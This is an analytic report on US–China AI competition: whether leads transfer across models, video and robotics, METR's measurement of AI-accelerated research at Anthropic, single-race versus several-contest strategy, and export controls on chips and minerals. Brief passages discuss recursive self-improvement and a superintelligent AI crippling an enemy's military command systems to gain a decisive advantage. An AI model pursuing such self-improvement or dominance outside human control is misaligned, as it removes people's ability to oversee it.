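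Code gives the user more control than a video generator does. The user can change the colour of a logo by editing a line or two, whereas a video generator may have to produce the whole shot again, which can change other things by accident. Code therefore suits animated graphics, explanatory videos and advertisements with frequently changing text, but it is much less useful for a realistic shot of a person running through rain.

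Chinese video companies have responded by building agents and editing tools around their models. ByteDance launched a production workspace and an editing assistant for its CapCut business in China, and MiniMax's new design tool uses several agents to turn a script into a finished film. American language models may take over the planning and editing of a film while Chinese models still generate many of its shots. The American companies would then earn some of the revenue from video without having the best video model.

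Protein design shows a similar division of work. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general models could design new proteins, usually a job for specialised biology models, by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

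Some robotics companies now build on language models. Google built its first Gemini Robotics model on Gemini 2.0, and Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, an open-weight Google model that understands pictures and text. But PaliGemma has only about 3 billion weights, and AgiBot built its GO-1 on a small open-weight Chinese model. A robot needs only enough language to understand instructions like "put the cup in the sink", and any company can download a model that does. The American lead in language models is largest in long coding and agent tasks, and those skills help a robot much less directly.

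### When AI speeds up AI research

The main argument that a lead in one area will carry over to others is that AI can help build better AI. A company whose models are best at coding and research would improve them faster, use the improved models to speed up further progress, and eventually pull ahead in every area that depends on software. Experts disagree about how likely this is. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

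METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Their main measurement was a 1.9-times speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They attributed about 80% of it to AI, the estimate that Tadepalli disputes.

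Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Other analyses of the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, rivals could copy part of what makes Anthropic fast, and its lead would be less durable than the speed-up suggests.

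*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose 60% of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better algorithms and 40% from larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7. If labour and research compute matter equally, which is close to the formula Tadepalli used, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do about seven times as much work (2.7² ≈ 7).

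Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12 times. Cotra argues that if the process feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

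Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind the American leader and keeps its old pace, while the leader permanently doubles its own. A year later, the American laboratory has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese one has made one. The gap has tripled, from half a year's worth of progress to one and a half. But the lag in months has grown only from six to nine, because the leader passed the Chinese laboratory's new level nine months earlier. The lag in months would therefore be slow to show such a speed-up.

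The example assumes that the follower gets no faster, which is unlikely. Chinese laboratories have strong coding models of their own and can still learn from American ones. METR's findings about Anthropic don't show how much AI speeds up research at Moonshot or Alibaba.

### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

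In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it can also mean AI that improves itself without people.

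Both accounts can be true. If AI makes coding ten times as fast but coding takes up only a third of researchers' time, the whole project becomes about 1.4 times as fast, because the other two-thirds takes as long as before. A company could therefore call AI a major factor and still find it hard to measure the effect on its overall progress. The later remark may also reflect newer models. Google had reasons to be cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview. METR's measurements are therefore better evidence than either statement, though they cover only Anthropic.

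### What better language models can't supply

Supporters of the several-contests view reply that some skills depend on factories, parts and customers. A language model may design a better robot joint, but someone still has to make the gear, fit the magnets and test whether the joint survives a month of work. China's robot companies have suppliers nearby and customers willing to test unfinished machines, and a better coding agent can't give an American company either of these.

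The limit on coding gains applies to robotics too. If half the time in a robot project goes into building parts, recording movements and running trials, then even instant software work could only halve the total. Better simulation or robots that learn from a few minutes of practice could shorten the physical work. DreamZero, for example, adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of recordings. But the failures in PVBench's mechanics tests suggest that generated video can't yet replace real trials.

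Recent history suggests that a lead in one area of AI does not necessarily carry over to others, at least within a few years. American companies have led in language models since ChatGPT came out in 2022, but over the same period Chinese companies became the largest makers of humanoid robots and came to include the most strong competitors in video generation. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, despite having strong language models.

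The future may differ from this history. People who expect a decisive lead think that AI will eventually do the engineering, plan the factories and direct the robots that build them. On that view, China's factories are an advantage only until American AI can organise new ones quickly. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If AI research speeds up dramatically within a year or two but new supply chains take a decade to build, the two countries could lead in different areas throughout the period that matters most.

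### What would settle the question

Some possible results would favour one position over the other.

| Observation | Evidence for carry-over | Evidence for separate contests |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers train the same robot on the same recordings, starting from a weak and then a strong video model | The strong video model leads to many more successes | The success rates are about equal |
| Robot models from all the main developers take a shared test | Companies with the best language or video models win with few robot recordings | Companies with the most robot recordings stay ahead |
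| METR repeats its assessment at several companies in 2027 | The speed-up grows, and the leaders pull away in video and robots too | The speed-up levels off or stays within coding and research |
| American companies build humanoids without Chinese parts | Costs fall quickly as AI improves design and production | Costs fall only as suppliers gain experience |

Researchers could run the first experiment now, because Alibaba and MiniMax have published the weights of Wan 2.2 and H3, which score very differently on the video tests. The third would take longer but is a more important test of the single-race view. If Anthropic or another American company kept doubling its pace while the United States' position in robotics stayed the same, even a very large lead in AI research would not have carried over to robotics.

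## Does the idea of a single race mislead strategy?

The idea of a single race misleads governments on most strategic choices, because a country gains little from a powerful model until its companies, factories and armed forces have learned to use it. The one serious exception is the possibility that AI soon takes over most of the work of improving AI, in which case a lead in the most capable models could outweigh every other lead.

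### Two different prizes

People in Washington who talk about "the AI race" may have either of two prizes in mind. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it with the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, meaning chips, models, applications and the companies that build on them, will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Customers who have trained staff and written software for one country's technology find it expensive to switch, so an early lead in customers can last.

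The other prize is AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three ideas that spread through policy circles under President Biden: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to get it would keep a lasting advantage. Some of President Trump's advisers disagree. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

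A country competing for customers wants to sell its chips widely, while a country racing to AGI wants to keep them from its rival. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai finds that the last three American administrations all treated China as the main competitor but pursued different aims. The first Trump administration tried to stop particular Chinese companies from getting American technology. The Biden administration tried to control the inputs that frontier AI needs, and the second Trump administration also wants to win the world market. The word "race" fits all of these policies, so it is little help in choosing between them.

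### Decisive strategic advantage

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the main argument for treating AGI as the prize. He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang on how a country might gain such an advantage. A superintelligent AI might hack and cripple an enemy's military command systems, or it might improve itself so quickly that its owner gains a scientific lead nobody can close.

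Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead when AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times as fast. By the time the best Chinese laboratory reaches the same point, the American one has made progress that would previously have taken five years. Both then improve at the faster speed, so the Chinese laboratory stays six months behind in time and five years behind in progress, measured at the old pace. The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical and far above the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic.

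Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the most developed current version of the argument. Anthropic names four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. It ranks capability first because better models attract customers and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. It also expects an advantage in compute to widen the lead over time, and thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

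Anthropic also says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Its version of the single-race view is therefore that one lead matters more than the others. Anthropic would gain from the limits it recommends on Chinese rivals, so its estimate of the stakes needs support from people who would not.

Wang doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow, as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building nuclear weapons. Graylin, a technology executive who worked on American companies' business in China for 35 years, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have to launch a surprise attack before its rival caught up, and that the response would devastate both sides.

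The Lowy Institute's Sam Roggeveen thinks the nuclear comparison can support either view. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered much in the Cold War. Being first therefore matters most when countries are already fighting for survival.

The comparison also fails on the point most important to Bostrom's argument. A strong AI model may help to build its successor, whereas owning an atomic bomb doesn't help a country design the next one much faster. History therefore shows that a technological lead alone does not bring domination, but it can't rule out that a lead would do so if it also sped up further progress.

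### Five contests instead of one

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre, who works at the American research institution RAND, divide the competition into five contests.

| Contest | The American position, in their view | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Building the best models | A fragile lead of a few months | More compute, energy and talent, with tighter security at laboratories |
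| Military and intelligence use | Slow buying, and no early access to new models | Joint development by government and companies |
| Use across the economy | Ahead in software, behind China in factories | Tax credits and grants for industrial AI, and retraining for workers |
| Supplying the world's AI technology | Strong in rich countries, weak in poorer ones | Help with finance and cloud access in emerging markets |
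| The "race to the bottom" on safety | Both countries tempted to cut corners | Crisis exercises and limited cooperation with China |

President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks treats the fourth contest as the whole race. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology and losing if 80% used China's. In the fifth contest, both countries can lose at once, and neither gains from being ahead.

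Kahl developed the idea in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). He expects an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines and factories. He thinks President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this outcome more likely.

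The situation at the end of 2026 fits Kahl's forecast well. American companies lead by a wide margin in agents, and Chinese companies make most of the humanoid robots and the strongest open-weight models. But people who expect AI to improve itself would predict the same pattern for now, since they think the decisive change is still to come.

### China's three priorities

Chan, whose testimony appeared earlier, sees Chinese developers as focused on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Their smaller budgets leave them little choice about efficiency. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Chan accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and reaching AGI were all that mattered.

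Some Chinese AI products have no close American equivalent. For example, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a smartphone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. According to Brookings, Chinese phones of this kind have had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat, so China's app companies can also slow adoption.

Chan's account is convincing about what Chinese companies do, but it is weaker evidence of what they want, because a company that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency whether or not it hopes to build AGI. If the shortage ended, some Chinese laboratories might spend as American ones do.

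### Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, mainly by spreading it through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding examined more than ten such technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity also changed armed forces slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

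The delay comes from the changes users have to make. A factory owner who replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding's reply to Anthropic's paper in ChinAI, gives a modern example. Three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents work.

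Wider adoption can outweigh better quality. Suppose the best model raises output by 10% in the companies that use it, and 30% of companies do. If those companies are of average size, the economy's output rises by about 3%. A weaker model that adds only 8% but reaches 60% of companies raises it by 4.8%. To match that, the better model would have to add 16%, twice the weaker model's gain, and a lead of a few months rarely makes a model twice as valuable for ordinary work.

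Ding's theory doesn't favour China, although people often cite it as if it did. About 28% of Chinese organisations use cloud computing, compared with about 60% in the United States, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Companies usually reach large AI models through the cloud, so low cloud use slows the spread of AI. Ding calls this China's "diffusion deficit".

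Chan and Ding both reject the idea of a single race but disagree about who is ahead in adoption. Chan puts China ahead, citing model downloads, phones and robots, while Ding puts the United States ahead, citing how widely businesses use technology. American companies' far higher AI revenue supports Ding, although low Chinese prices and American companies' sales abroad account for part of the gap.

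A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers AI that improves itself. Ding allows that AI could differ from earlier technologies, but still expects changes inside organisations to take time. The objection has some force, because an AI agent can rewrite some of a company's software, while an electric motor could not rearrange a factory. But agents can't shorten some steps, such as winning a regulator's approval or persuading staff to trust a new system. Ding's history is therefore good evidence about AI's ordinary economic effects and much weaker evidence about the sudden acceleration that Bostrom and Anthropic have in mind.

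### What Beijing says it wants

China's main policy for using AI is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as AI Plus. It sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, and supports open-source models. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI. It does call for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, which frontier models also need.

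Chinese leaders still see themselves in a competition. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* recounts that in 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, up from six in the previous one. He told DigiChina that the plan's language resembles that of the American Action Plan, with phrases such as "fierce international competition". The five-year plan also calls on the country to "explore" the development of AGI.

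Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that adoption and AGI are two parts of one strategy. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 that included new routes to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to gain the advantage in AI.

Part of Jamestown's evidence depends on how it translates the Chinese term for AGI and which targets it counts as related to AGI. Transformer points out that the term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a single great breakthrough less strongly. Jamestown also links the AI Plus targets for agents and devices to AGI, although a country could meet them with ordinary phones and office software. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a tool for their economic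 and political goals. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute for an AGI project, but public documents wouldn't reveal a secret one.

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks about it openly, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the final goal.

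Some Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that general intelligence needs a body that can act in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that leading Chinese scientists see no conflict between practical AI and AGI. China's investment in robots may therefore serve both goals, which makes the contrast between an American race to AGI and a Chinese race to build machines too simple.

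Beijing may also be starting to treat its best models as strategic assets. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, describes Xi again praising open source while news reports said the government was considering export limits on advanced Chinese models. China is best described as competing with the United States across AI and pursuing frontier models as one aim among several.

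Chinese commentators often reject the idea of a race. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a commentary in China Daily, urged the leading countries to turn competition into cooperation. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see China's diplomacy on AI rules as a way of competing. Chinese calls for cooperation may be sincere and also serve China's interests, so they aren't enough to establish what Beijing wants.

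### Where the two views lead to different decisions

The table compares the policies that follow from each view if a government takes it to its conclusion.

| Decision | If the first country to reach far more capable AI wins | If countries compete in several areas |
|---|---|---|
| Money and electricity | Build data centres for the largest models | Also pay for hospitals, factories and small firms to use existing models |
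| Open-weight models | Keep the strongest models closed, because a rival can download them | Support strong open models, so that developers don't all build on Chinese ones |
| Robots and parts | Rely on advanced AI to organise new factories later | Build up suppliers now |
| Armed forces | Get the newest model first | Shorten testing, approval and training |
| Safety rules | Use a large lead to take more care, or drop the rules for fear of losing | Agree on limited rules with China while competing |

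Data centres are the most expensive of these choices. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029, and Chan warns of a giant, risky bet on AGI. Y. Tony Yang notes in Asia Times that data centres may use about 9% of American electricity by 2030, while China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But data centres also serve ordinary customers, so much of the spending would help adoption even if AGI never arrived.

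The Trump administration's Action Plan already departs from the AGI version of the race by supporting open-weight models, partly to compete with China's. Anthropic objects that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Companies also mix technology from both countries, which weakens the idea that customers must choose between an American and a Chinese ecosystem. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

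Wang describes being told at a San Francisco party that nobody needs to worry about manufacturing because AI will solve it. If that is wrong, waiting could do serious harm, since suppliers of motors, magnets and gears take years to build up. If AI did transform manufacturing soon, government support for suppliers would be partly wasted, but much of the equipment and many of the skilled workers would still be useful.

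Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability to military use within weeks. Graylin replies that American approval for secret work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that American forces used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan operations against Iran in 2026. If the reports are right, slow approval delayed military use by far more than the few months that separate American and Chinese models.

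People who see several AI contests rather than a single race also disagree about China's armed forces. Kahl and Mitre think the Chinese state can turn commercial technology into weapons faster than the United States can, while Ding says China lags well behind in sharing technology between civilian and military users. Secrecy makes both claims hard to check.

Anthropic uses the single-race view to argue for more care on safety. It says that when Chinese models are close behind, companies feel pressure to release products sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them. A lead of a year or two would give both time. Anthropic also says safety practice is weaker in China, where only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Ding doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer and cites a mathematical model in which extra competitors raise the danger in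 some conditions and lower it in others.

A lead over China would not remove the pressure that American laboratories put on each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI passed one another in the rankings several times in 2026. A lead over China would make development safer only if the companies agreed, or the law required them, to use some of the extra time for testing.

### How companies used the race in Washington

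Transformer's article draws on a study by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They traced how technology companies invoked China when lobbying for many different policies.

- In 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that limits on technology such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts.
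- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead.
- OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

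Other evidence suggests that the argument works on politicians. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour AI regulation start talking about beating the Chinese. Lawfare quotes a Republican senator, a Democratic senator and industry lobbyists using similar language, some of them in favour of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbyists' activity on AI had risen by 265% in three years, although this figure doesn't show how many lobbyists mentioned China.

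People have also used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cites it to argue for tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Companies have used it to ask for less regulation, but *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report by the European think tank CERRE, finds that the idea has moved Washington towards asserting state influence over the AI industry, as China does.

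The study's critics have a point when they separate the lobbying from the competition. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, says in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) that the competition is real but that people use it to win policies that should stand on their own merits. Jamestown's evidence also counts against Transformer's claim that the race story rests on a misunderstanding of China's aims. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* directs the charge at China instead, reporting that accounts used AI to make posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

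The study is good evidence that companies found the China argument useful, but weaker evidence that the argument changed decisions, because Pentagon budgets and export controls had other causes, including real concern about China's armed forces. Transformer also has ties to the people it writes about. It discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supported institutions that shaped the Biden administration's policy, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

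### Replies to the several-contests view

Anthropic's first reply is that all the contests need compute, so the country with the most chips has an advantage in each of them. The evidence only partly supports this. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its companies make most humanoid robots and several of the best video models. Compute will matter more for adoption as people give agents longer tasks, and Beijing seems to expect this. Schaefer reads the new five-year plan as an effort to pool computing power and move companies to shared cloud services.

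A second reply is that some leads matter far more than others. Kahl and Mitre list their five contests without ranking them, and a country could win most of them and still lose the most important one. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might have given the government early access, but says the rules are unclear. Graylin argues that such leads are brief, since OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on new cybersecurity tests.

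The reply is sound, but it applies to more than frontier models. A lead matters most when a rival can't buy, copy or do without the product. A country without a good video generator can rent one, so the stakes are fairly low. In a war, a country that can't make drone motors may have nobody to buy them from. By this test, parts and drones rank near the top, alongside models that can break into computer systems.

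oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign policy institute, adds that the stakes depend on the country. Frontier models, compute and talent matter most in the contest between the two superpowers, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their needs without building it.

The most serious objection to dividing AI competition into many contests is that doing so can hide a loss in the one that decides the rest. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a belief in San Francisco and Washington that whoever automates AI research first wins. A government could take this seriously even if it thought it unlikely. Suppose it puts the chance at one in ten and considers losing that race 20 times as bad as falling behind in robotics, which it regards as certain if it does nothing. If the loss in robotics counts as 1, the expected loss at the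 frontier is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

This argument can justify almost any spending if the imagined loss is large enough. The government also has to ask how much its next dollar would change the odds. American companies already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute without public money, so another subsidy for data centres may change very little. The same sum could create suppliers of robot parts that the United States now lacks.

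## What can export controls do if there are several contests?

American export controls can slow China where computing power is the scarce input, mainly in coding, agents and services with many users. They do much less in robots, drones and vehicles, where China controls many of the scarce parts and has export controls of its own. The American controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who used to buy from Nvidia.

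### What Nvidia may sell to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that the rules still allowed, and the US government later restricted some of those. One of them, the H20, has less than a sixth of the H100's rated processing power but reads data from its memory faster, so it is poor for training large models but good for running them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

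In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence for such chips, but they now consider applications case by case.

The change covers chips with a *total processing performance* below 21,000. This score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips score above that limit and still face a presumption of refusal.

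The rule also caps a chip's total shipments to China at half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and the seller has to show that exports won't delay American orders. Once American companies stop buying the H200, the number that Nvidia may send to China will stop growing too. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

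Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in its latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, or about 4% of the roughly two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

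### Beijing's limits on the same chips

China restricts these chips as well. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In August 2026 they began to approve H200 deliveries case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. The American rule of January keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so few chips could satisfy both governments.

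Some of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's choice rather than an effect of American rules. Beijing's limits also weaken the case for selling chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But Nvidia can't keep that market if Chinese officials want companies to buy from Huawei.

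### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already supply such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

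The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier, 760 chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but they could repeat DeepSeek's 2024 V3 run in about four months. The threshold therefore rules out training a new frontier model on rented chips without a licence but allows smaller projects.

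Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because American officials see a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.

The rule exempts the recommender systems of shops and social media companies. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but it needs a licence to rent large numbers of chips for Seedance. The exemption still helps models like Seedance a little if it lets ByteDance use more of its own chips for them.

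### Chipmaking tools

A ban on chips leads the buyer to make its own, so the United States also restricts the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the limits on these machines. The agency's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the limits to more goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the 2024 rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

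The most important machine that Chinese factories can't buy is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography system from the Dutch company ASML, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. They instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and build up each fine pattern in several exposures, and every extra exposure can introduce a fault.

As an invented example, suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure leaves 98% of the chips usable. With one exposure per layer, 82% of the chips survive (0.98^10). With four exposures per layer, 45% survive (0.98^40), so the factory gets about half as many working chips from the same silicon and needs four times as much machine time for those layers. A ban on the machines that can print each layer in one exposure can therefore raise the cost of every chip.

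Congress may go further. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban the export of all ASML immersion deep ultraviolet machines to China, whose factories now depend on them. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the limits on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months.

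### When the controlled export is a model

Export controls can also apply to a model itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Withdrawing a model immediately cuts off anyone collecting its answers for distillation, but it also cuts off paying customers.

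The November rule on rented chips, by contrast, deleted an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the government never enforced it.

### China's controls on minerals

China has similar power over the materials in motors and chips. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Only one of the two groups of its export controls is on hold.

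| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences since April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in strong magnets | In force |
| Expansion of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite items, and some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
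| Ban on sales to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the American military, December 2024 | All goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

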